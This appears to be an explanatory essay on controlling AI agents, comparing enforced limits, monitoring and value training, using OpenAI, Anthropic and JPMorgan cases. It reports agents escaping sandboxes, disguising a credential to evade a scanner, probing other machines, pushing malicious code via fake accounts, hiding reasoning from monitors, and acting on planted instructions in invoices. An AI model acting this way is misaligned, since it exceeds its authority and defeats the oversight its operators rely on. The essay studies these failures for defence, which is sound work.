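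Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated settings, including office work, banking and travel booking. The material the agent reads includes instructions planted by attackers. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, meaning that its guarantees follow from the design and don't depend on the model resisting each attack. An undefended system completed 84%, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth.

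The guarantee covers what the agent does but not everything it writes, so a hidden instruction could still make it summarise an email misleadingly. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and a policy that accepted account numbers from emails would let the fraudster's invoice through. The design is also a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps come from the untrusted text.

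### JPMorgan and other people's agents

Banks also have to decide what to do about agents that belong to their customers or to technology firms rather than to the bank. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, because of the risk to clients and to the bank. According to CNBC's report that day, which Brown summarises, an outside agent could still see some data, such as an account balance, through a connector like Plaid, which links bank accounts to other apps. It could not send money or pay a bill, and the bank gave no date for allowing either.

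Limiting an agent's authority applies the principle of least privilege to somebody else's software. A customer who gives an agent his banking password lets it do everything he can do, even if he only wanted help with his budget. A read-only connector lets it see only the balance. The bank's policy requires both the customer and the bank to authorise a payment, and the bank has not done so, so the agent cannot pay the customer's electricity bill even if he has authorised it to.

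JPMorgan enforces the two parts of this decision differently. The connector has no function for sending money, so nobody has to watch for payments through it. Blocking an agent that logs in with a customer's password is harder, because the bank must first detect the agent. A spokesperson quoted by Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, said the bank refuses access "when we detect a third-party agent". This limit therefore depends on monitoring, and an agent that passed for the customer would presumably get in.

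There is little public evidence that outside agents had already caused trouble at banks. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it. JPMorgan also has commercial reasons to control access. CNBC reported that the bank was piloting its own agent, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 dispute with Plaid that ended in an agreement for paid access to the bank's data.

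Other banks have set different limits. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to AI models in August 2026, letting them place trades with the user's approval but not make payments or withdraw money. By mid-November JPMorgan was also blocking agents that shopped with a customer's card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Some U.S. banks, worried about their own agents, were tightening controls on them too, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

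### Where limits fall short

A limit can only deal with cases its writer had in mind. Fail-safe defaults help with unforeseen actions, because the system refuses anything not on the list, but not with unforeseen uses of a listed action. For example, the company might let the invoice agent email suppliers to query a bill, and the agent might use this to promise early payment in return for a discount.

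Brown makes the same point about an agent that handles expenses. Someone could talk the agent into approving a fake reimbursement even if it has exactly the right access. Defenders of limits accept this, but reply that a narrow permission caps the damage, since the agent still can't touch the payroll. Someone has to decide in advance how much damage is tolerable.

Permitted actions can also add up to something the company would never have permitted. If a fraudster persuades the invoice agent to make twelve payments of £4,900, each one is under the £5,000 limit, but they total £58,800. A cumulative limit would reduce the loss. With a cap of £20,000 per supplier per week, the gateway would refuse the fifth payment, because it would bring the total to £24,500, and the company would lose £19,600.

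But if the fraudster had three false suppliers, he could send four payments to each and still collect the full £58,800. A weekly cap on total payments would limit the loss, although the company would have to set it high enough for its busiest week. A cumulative limit also requires the gateway to keep a record of earlier payments and check it before each new one. That makes it partly a form of monitoring, but the gateway acts on the record immediately.

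Permissions that seem reasonable alone can be harmful together. An agent that may both read the payroll files and email suppliers can leak everyone's salary. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "confinement" for letting a program use data while ensuring that it can't release them. A simple way to get some of this effect is to separate duties, so that the agent that reads the payroll can't send messages outside the company. This gets harder as a company adds agents, because it has to consider what they could do together. If the payroll agent can leave a note for the agent that emails suppliers, the salaries could still leak.

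Tight limits also make agents less useful, as the tasks lost under CaMeL show. A JPMorgan customer who wants an agent to pay his bills has to pay them himself or bank elsewhere. Saltzer and Schroeder thought protection had to be easy to use, or people would not apply it correctly. Users of agents sometimes widen permissions just to stop the requests for approval.

Engineers usually respond by making access temporary instead of refusing it. Stripe, a payments company, does this with a virtual card that an agent can use only once. PYMNTS reports that the card gets agents' purchases through, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

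Short-lived credentials also limit the damage if someone steals them. At thirty invoices an hour, an agent whose token expires after ten minutes could pay out at most £25,000 before it had to request another, compared with £1.8 million over a twelve-hour night. But this limit disappears if the system renews the token without checking anything.

Finally, barriers contain flaws. Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor depends on things outside it, such as correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. He also warned that anyone who helped build the system could leave a hidden way around the checks. Agents make this problem worse because they can search for flaws themselves. Hong mentions recent incidents in which "rogue" agents gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service, among other systems.

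Separate credentials and cumulative caps reduce what an intruder can do with any one flaw. But the gateway records only the requests that pass through it. If an agent has found another route to the bank, those records will look normal, and the company will need another way to detect this.

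## The case for monitoring first

People who would put monitoring first see the gateway's blind spot as one example of a wider problem. Nobody can list in advance everything a capable agent might do, so nobody can write a complete set of limits for it. Supporters of this approach would start with a small deployment, watch it closely and stop the agent when something goes wrong. They would use what they learn to decide which limits to set before expanding the agent's use.

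Suppose the invoice company starts its agent on twenty invoices a day, and a clerk reviews everything it does. In the second week, she notices that the agent has been promising suppliers early payment in return for discounts, which nobody had thought to forbid. The company can then restrict the agent's emails to a few standard queries. If the company had given the agent every invoice from the start, it might already have made such promises to hundreds of suppliers.

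*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, to AI. Courts and scholars have long accepted that instructions leave gaps, which the agent has to fill by working out what the person wants or by asking. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't specify which website to use, what the agent may sell or how it may advertise. Kolt concludes that authority develops through repeated interpretation and discussion. If so, the user can't correct the agent's interpretation until she sees it.

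Tests before release have a similar gap, because they cover only the failures testers think of. OpenAI writes that "unknown unknowns" appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. To find them, it has described using a model to read conversations for signs that the AI failed to help, including signs that users give without realising it. Monitoring of this kind can therefore find faults that nobody has reported, which an enforced limit can't do.

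### OpenAI's long-running model

The clearest statement of the view is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It concerns an unreleased general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring, and saw behaviour that its tests before deployment had missed.

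The new model differed from earlier models mainly in its persistence. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, while the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one internal test, a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have blocked access to GitHub, but the model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, so the sandbox had probably looked safer than it was.

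OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by another AI model. Only a training technique had leaked, so the harm was slight. If the model had published customers' bank details, closing the submission would have come too late.

In another case, the model was trying to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had already submitted successful answers. These were private, but the model tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and explained both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning that it was getting round the scanner.

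### Reading the whole trajectory

The scanner looked for one suspicious pattern in one action. Many safeguards for AI assistants also check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and ask the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found that it could no longer tell from such checks where a long session was heading, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The invoice agent, for example, might search a shared folder, copy a line of text and fill in a web form. These are all ordinary office tasks, but together they can amount to a payment made with somebody else's bank password.

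Checks on single actions also produce too many false alarms in long sessions. Suppose a check wrongly stops one in every thousand harmless actions. A session of 2,000 harmless actions would set off two false alarms on average, and about 86% of sessions that long would have at least one. A more lenient check would interrupt less but let more harmful actions through. Someone who reads the whole session can often see that an odd step makes sense in context.

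After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had been losing track of them in long sessions. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

It also built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews it and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Because the monitor can intervene while the agent is still working, it is a control in Manheim and Homewood's sense. But unlike the bank's £5,000 ceiling, it depends on software correctly judging what the agent is doing.

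To test the monitoring, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one miss, the model started a second agent with its usual safeguards switched off, although the task didn't require that. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some of other employees' machines. In a third, after its commands had stopped responding, it issued an instruction that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the instruction timed out.

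Some of these may have been minor only by luck. An access limit presumably kept the model out of the other employees' machines, and a malfunction prevented the mass shutdown.

The test is encouraging but fairly weak. OpenAI gives no count of what the safeguards caught or missed. It also notes that a rerun can differ from the original, because models behave somewhat randomly and the situations were hard to recreate exactly. If the model behaved well the second time, the monitor had nothing to catch. Reruns of old failures also can't show how the monitor would handle new kinds of failure, which are the main worry of people who want monitoring first. OpenAI has since restored limited access, and in July it reported that it had observed no serious evasion for several weeks.

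### OpenAI's routine monitoring

OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents before it published this case. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as it stood in March. After each session ended, GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, reviewed the whole conversation, including the instructions and the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it categorised any suspicious behaviour, rated its severity and alerted staff. Staff saw only the sessions that looked problematic, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

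| | OpenAI's figures, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Period | Five months |
| Sessions monitored | Tens of millions |
| Share of traffic not covered | Less than 0.1% |
| Alerts at the highest severity | None from real conversations |
| Alerts at moderate severity | About 1,000, many from deliberate tests by staff |
| Share of misbehaviour missed | Unknown |

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. Only 0.1% of sessions were not covered, but out of tens of millions that is still tens of thousands. Most of the uncovered traffic came from custom or local set-ups, so it may also have been less typical than the rest.

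The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others that they had not. This is weak evidence of how much it missed, because employees can report only what they notice. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, although OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

OpenAI's monitoring mostly found agents trying too hard to finish a task. One agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around the restriction, including hiding what it was doing, before switching to a method that complied. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agents had motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

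Monitoring showed that the fault was partly in the company's instructions. A limit on the agent's access would have blocked the attempt without revealing why the agent made it.

The March system's 30 minutes began only when the session ended, a weakness that long-running models made worse. If an agent worked from Monday to Friday and did something harmful on Monday afternoon, a reviewer would not hear about it until Friday. The monitor that OpenAI described in July removes this delay for the long-running model because it reads the session while the model is still working.

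OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a larger system with four automated layers. The first uses activation probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. The next three are a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. A human response follows. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. A week before that publication, Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), published by the evaluation group METR, had reported gaps in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July.

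Even OpenAI puts monitoring first only at some stages. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out an approach that contains models in sandboxes during research and relies on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start to use them.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Monitoring is harder when serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor flags 95% of the harmful sessions (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

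| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 998,990 |

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions, yet fewer than 1% of its alerts are real because the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, is so low. With so many harmless sessions, even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

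If each alert takes fifteen minutes to check, the reviewers need about 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one person's time. They will see about 105 false alerts for every real one. A session that lasted several days would take much longer than fifteen minutes to understand. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred alerts may also check the next one less carefully. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one real alert in five, the company catches 7.6 of the ten harmful sessions instead of 9.5.

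Higher recall wouldn't reduce this work, because a monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions would still raise the same thousand false alerts. A stricter alert threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, leaving 100 false alerts, but if recall fell to 70% as a result, the company would miss three harmful sessions. That might be acceptable if the harm is a duplicate payment that the supplier will return, but much less so if it is a leak of the whole payroll.

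OpenAI's March figures look better than this example. A thousand moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions is a rate below 0.01%. The monitor may raise very few false alarms, or it may have a high threshold and miss more harmful sessions. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many it missed.

A second check can reduce the reviewers' workload. Suppose a slower, more thorough monitor examines every alert, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. The reviewers then receive about 50 false alerts and nine real ones, which take about 15 hours to review. This is probably part of why OpenAI uses layers. But the calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is less likely if both use the same model.

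A small deployment avoids much of the problem because people can read a large share of the sessions, but it reveals less about rare harms. If ten sessions in a million are harmful, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 1% chance of including even one. Limited deployment is good for finding frequent failures, such as a model that often tests the limits of its sandbox. But a company could run a careful trial, see nothing wrong and still encounter a rare failure after it expands.

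### Agents that are too fast or too opaque

Kolt doubts that monitoring, as agency theory describes it, will work well on AI agents. Monitoring is difficult even with people, because full information about their work may cost too much or require the expertise the employer hired them to provide. For instance, a company may be unable to tell whether an outside engineer followed the safety standards. Sometimes nobody can judge the work at the time, as with an investment adviser's decisions.

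Kolt argues that AI agents make these problems worse. Their speed and scale make them expensive to monitor, and they may take actions that people find unpredictable or hard to understand. Some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are difficult to evaluate. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a basic problem in asking people to monitor "systems designed to improve on human performance".

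The usual reply is to have AI do the monitoring. OpenAI's figures suggest that this largely solves the problem of speed, since no human team could have read tens of millions of sessions in five months. A monitor also doesn't need to be better than the agent at the agent's work. Judging whether the invoice agent negotiated a good discount requires knowledge of the supplier and the market, but noticing that the agent logged in with a clerk's password requires much less. So Kolt's objection applies more strongly to poor decisions within an agent's authority than to obvious attempts to exceed it.

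Kolt considers AI monitors promising but dangerous. They are subject to the same risks as the agents they monitor. If monitoring leads people to trust agents more, they may also give those agents more to do, so a monitor's failure would cause wider damage.

Opacity is a harder objection to answer. The long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was evading the scanner, so a monitor reading that reasoning could easily detect the evasion. Later models may reveal less. In September, Marcus (2026) cited in *Red Alert* a report in The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models show less of their thinking. A few days later, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that leaked details had briefly made things look even worse than they were, but he was still alarmed by how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

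Activation probes may help, because they read a model's internal activity instead of what it writes. But researchers need to know which internal patterns go with misbehaviour, and they are least likely to know this for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before. Some models also behave differently when they detect monitoring.

### Who acts on an alert

Kolt also points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them, which would be true even of a perfect monitor. An alert changes nothing unless someone has the authority to stop the agent and is ready to use it, and the payments manager may be on holiday or reluctant to upset suppliers. Kolt notes that shutting down an agent can be very expensive when important work depends on it. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, early signals did not lead anyone to stop them.

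Defenders of monitoring reply that the monitor can be allowed to pause a session, so nobody has to be awake when the alert arrives. A pause is much easier to justify than a shutdown because the agent can resume within minutes if the alert was false. But someone still has to decide whether the agent should resume, and in OpenAI's July design the user decides. The user wants the task finished and may not be the one harmed if it goes wrong. A clerk with twenty unpaid invoices, for example, has a good reason to let the agent carry on. The company could require a second person, such as the payments manager, to approve resuming any session with a serious alert.

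OpenAI's behaviour gives some evidence that a company will act on what it sees even when doing so sets it back. It withdrew a model that its staff liked and used. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an employee, writing as roon, who took this as a good sign for safety because the pause slowed the company's own work. Mowshowitz also quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported in August that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Heath reported that the company had paused the training of Astra for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run.

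Senior managers could weigh these decisions over days or weeks, so the decisions don't show that an engineer on night duty would halt an important session because of a single ambiguous alert.

Acting on each alert may not be enough either. Mowshowitz accepts that learning from deployment can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but compares patching one symptom after another to "sitting on a time bomb". In July, OpenAI partly addressed a cause by training the model to retain its instructions. Its rewritten instructions in March, which reduced the incidents without ending them, look more like a patch. Similarly, after discovering the discount offers, the invoice company could ban the word "discount" from the agent's emails, or it could try to find out why the agent treated negotiation as permitted.

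Monitoring first also makes sense only if the company can withstand the first failure. The NanoGPT result stayed public knowledge after OpenAI removed it, and a payment to a fraudster may be equally hard to reverse. At twenty invoices a day and £5,000 an invoice, the worst day of the trial would cost £100,000. The company has to decide whether it can bear that loss, and set the daily cap accordingly, before the clerk has watched the agent pay any invoices.

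## The case for shaping the agent's aims and judgement

A daily cap limits what the invoice company can lose, and the clerk learns of any loss the next morning. Until then, the agent has to decide some things for itself. Suppose at two in the morning the gateway refuses a payment because the supplier's account number doesn't match the one on file. The agent has found a clerk's online banking password in a shared folder. It could leave the invoice for staff, or log in as the clerk and pay. No rule mentions the password and nobody is watching, so the outcome depends on what the agent is disposed to do.

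People who hold the third view would put most of their effort into shaping the agent's aims and judgement, because they expect such cases to multiply as agents improve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that its models make fewer errors as they become more capable, but also get better at reaching a goal in unexpected ways, often by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Adding restrictions helps less as agents get better at finding what the existing ones leave out. An agent that understood why the gateway refused the payment, and acted on that understanding, wouldn't need a rule about passwords.

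Shaping an agent's aims and judgement corresponds to what Simons calls beliefs systems and interactive control. It also resembles Ouchi's clan control, with training in place of a profession's norms.

### Written values, training and asking first

Developers start by writing down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do, and to raise disagreements openly instead of working around them. Anthropic also calls for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

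OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the company that built the product, then the user's. Text that the model finds in a document or a tool result has no authority by default. On long tasks, the model should keep to an agreed scope, which covers the side effects it may cause and when it should stop and ask. A model that had fully learned these rules would treat the hidden line in the fraudster's invoice as a fact about the invoice, not as an order. CaMeL aims for the same result through the design of the system around the model, whereas training does not guarantee it.

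Developers also train models on the documents they publish, because publishing alone doesn't change a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences became the reward in further training. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used a more direct method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), teaching models the text of the safety rules and training them to reason about it before answering. Both methods rely on the model generalising from its training examples to new situations.

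The company that uses the agent can add its own instructions. The finance director might write, "If a payment needs access you don't have, stop and tell the payments manager." This is interactive control in which the agent starts the exchange, and it works only if the payments manager considers the question properly.

### Two tests with a weakened sandbox

In November 2026 Anthropic published test results that bear on whether shaping an agent's aims and judgement changes what it does. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

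Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described a second test in more detail. Siren gives a model a routine software or operations task inside one of 26 sandboxes with known weaknesses. Something that would make the task easier, such as a password, a file or a simulated internet service, sits just outside. The model is never told that it may leave. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. A secure sandbox surrounds the weak one so an escape can't affect real systems. Six models went through the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

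Siren counts three things separately. A model may reach outside the sandbox or try to, it may use what it finds there, and it may use it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports the results of both tests:

| Model | Used outside material (first test, over 1,800 scenarios) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
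|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The last three Siren figures are a range for the newest models as a group. Mythos 5 misused outside material in about 440 scenarios, and each of the newest models did so in about 10 to 30.

The newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They fairly often looked at what the gap exposed, but seldom went on to do something clearly unauthorised. At the invoice company, opening the shared folder would be an example of looking, while logging in with the clerk's password would be clearly unauthorised. The company might object to both, especially if the folder held the payroll.

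These results show that conduct changed a lot from one model to the next. They don't isolate the cause, because the models differ in many ways besides their training on boundaries. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic hasn't settled the question either. The company's researchers think that examples and practice environments that taught the models to respect limits may have helped, along with other factors they haven't identified.

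The evidence about instructions is better because Anthropic could give the same model the same scenarios with different wording. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules made each model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. One rule was to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". A model that had reached outside in 30% of scenarios would do so in roughly 1% to 10% with these instructions.

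Removing sources of pressure, such as deadlines and cost warnings, changed the rate by at most six percentage points. When Anthropic removed wording that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Much of the reaching outside therefore probably came from models interpreting a vague grant of authority broadly. A finance director who writes "do whatever it takes to clear the backlog" risks a similarly broad interpretation.

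Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which reduced how often they reached outside it by 7 to 33 points. Without the tool, a model that found a weakness could only exploit it or ignore it. The tool resembles the meetings where Simons wanted subordinates to report bad news.

With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode all in place, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero for every model except Mythos 5. But auto mode checks each action before it runs, so the combined result can't be attributed to instructions and training alone.

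Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't show that, because every scenario included a flaw in the sandbox, and a sound sandbox would have contained all six models whatever their instructions. According to 杨, Anthropic itself warns that these measures don't replace configuring and repairing the sandbox, and that the rates don't predict how often models escape in real use. Even a low rate adds up over time. If an agent came across one such flaw every day and misused 1% of them, it would do so three or four times a year.

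### Did the models know it was a test?

A model might also have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Mythos 5.2's output expressed this suspicion more often than that of other recent Claude models, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Cheema examines Anthropic's disclosures about this in a different set of tests, its automated behavioural audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

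Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, and behaved perfectly whenever it did. All its lapses would then fall in the other 57%, where the rate would be about 5.4% instead of 3.1%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. For suspicion to explain the whole difference, Mythos 5.2 would have had to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios and behave perfectly in all of those. That share is high but possible for a model that is good at spotting tests, and the audits don't give the share for these scenarios.

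The same dispute has arisen over a more serious incident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

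Mythos 5 had the access to push malicious code using fake accounts, but not the authority, so little besides its own judgement could have stopped it. Later models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI examined them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

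Training can also improve one kind of conduct without improving another. In Siren, Mythos 5.1 misused outside material about half as often as Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to. The invoice agent's respect for its sandbox is therefore poor evidence that its account of the night's work is honest.

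### Whether an agent's answers show that it understands

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises a more basic objection. When a manager delegates to a person, her instructions leave out much of what she wants. The employee learns it through training, colleagues and conversation. If the manager suspects a misunderstanding, she can ask, "Do you see why this matters?" and adjust her explanation based on the answer.

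The paper's example is an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines minor requests, dozens of times an hour. She wants it to keep unpublished work confidential and to stay on good terms with collaborators. The paper calls these broad purposes distal reasons, and calls narrower ones, such as the intention to send a particular draft, proximal reasons. A system can serve its proximal reasons perfectly and still fail its distal ones. For example, a self-driving car might brake and merge flawlessly while ignoring its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

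An agent will also answer the manager's question, probably well, but a good answer may not show how it will act. The agent hasn't trained in a profession or picked up the habits of an office, and a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. It may explain well why passwords are private because it has learned what such explanations look like, and still log in as the clerk that night.

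The paper's remedy is to write down the distal reasons before the agent starts. The person responsible sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the document for the next round. The paper names four points where this can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The finance director might forget to mention other people's passwords, an engineer might turn her wishes into a clumsy instruction, the agent might not follow it, or the clerk might miss the breach in the log. The remedy therefore depends partly on monitoring, but to improve the instructions rather than to catch each act in time.

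Defenders of training can also reply that companies should test what the agent does and give less weight to what it says. By the paper's own standard, a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would have been different had the reason been different. The invoice company can test this by running the same invoice a hundred times, adding a note to half the runs that the supplier is under investigation for fraud, and checking whether the agent holds the payment only when the note is there. Nobody could run this test on an employee. Conversation isn't such a reliable check on people either, since Kidder, Peabody's managers could talk to their trader whenever they liked.

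This reply seems right but incomplete. For routine work, a company may well learn more from such tests than from an interview. But the tests show how the agent ordinarily behaves only if it treats the trial invoices as real, and the Mythos 5.2 results leave doubt about whether it does.

### The hidden costs of control

Experiments with people offer another argument for relying on good dispositions, because they suggest that limits can do damage. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired participants in a game. One, in effect a worker, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, in effect an employer, who started with none. The employer received two points for each point the worker gave. The employer could either impose a minimum or leave the worker free to choose. Workers said in advance how much they would give in each case.

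A purely selfish worker would give nothing if left free, so imposing the minimum ought to pay. On average it didn't:

| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given when imposed | Average given when left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Employers who imposed a minimum of 10 earned 35 points on average, while those who didn't earned 46. The minimum forced selfish workers to give something, but others who would have given much more cut back. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom to choose. In another version, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 themselves, and workers gave considerably more than when the employer had chosen it, so the employer's distrust seems to have mattered more than the limit itself.

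This probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. The invoice agent gives up nothing of its own by working carefully, and there is no good reason to think a £5,000 ceiling offends it. But a language model has learned from human writing, and could imitate resentful workers without resenting anything. Siren gives some evidence against this, because stating the rules made all six models less likely to cross a boundary. However, Falk and Kosfeld measured something different, which was how much people gave beyond the minimum. A closer test would be to tell an agent to check at least two fields on every invoice and see whether it stops checking the other five.

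The finding applies more clearly to the staff around the agent. If the finance director requires the payments manager to get a countersignature for every change to the agent's settings, the manager may do only what the procedure requires, even on the night the agent finds the password.

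## Whether monitoring distorts the behaviour it measures

Critics of performance measurement argue that once staff know a number matters to their managers, they try to improve that number, and the record can get better while the work gets worse. If AI agents react in the same way, monitoring could make its own evidence unreliable.

The complaint that monitoring distorts behaviour mixes up recording what someone does, telling them about the recording, and rewarding or punishing them for what it shows. The invoice company can log every payment without telling the agent. It can also tell the agent in its instructions that staff read the log. Or it can score each night's log for speed and have a developer train the model to score higher. Most of the evidence of harm concerns rewards and punishments.

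### Metric fixation and two laws

The historian Jerry Muller wrote *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) about metric fixation. He uses the term for the belief that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience, combined with a faith in publishing the numbers and attaching rewards and penalties to them. Muller does not object to measurement itself, and thinks figures often help professionals who use them to examine their own work. Simons's diagnostic control becomes metric fixation when managers stop asking what the target leaves out.

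The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors by pupils' test results. The contractors taught the pupils the test questions.

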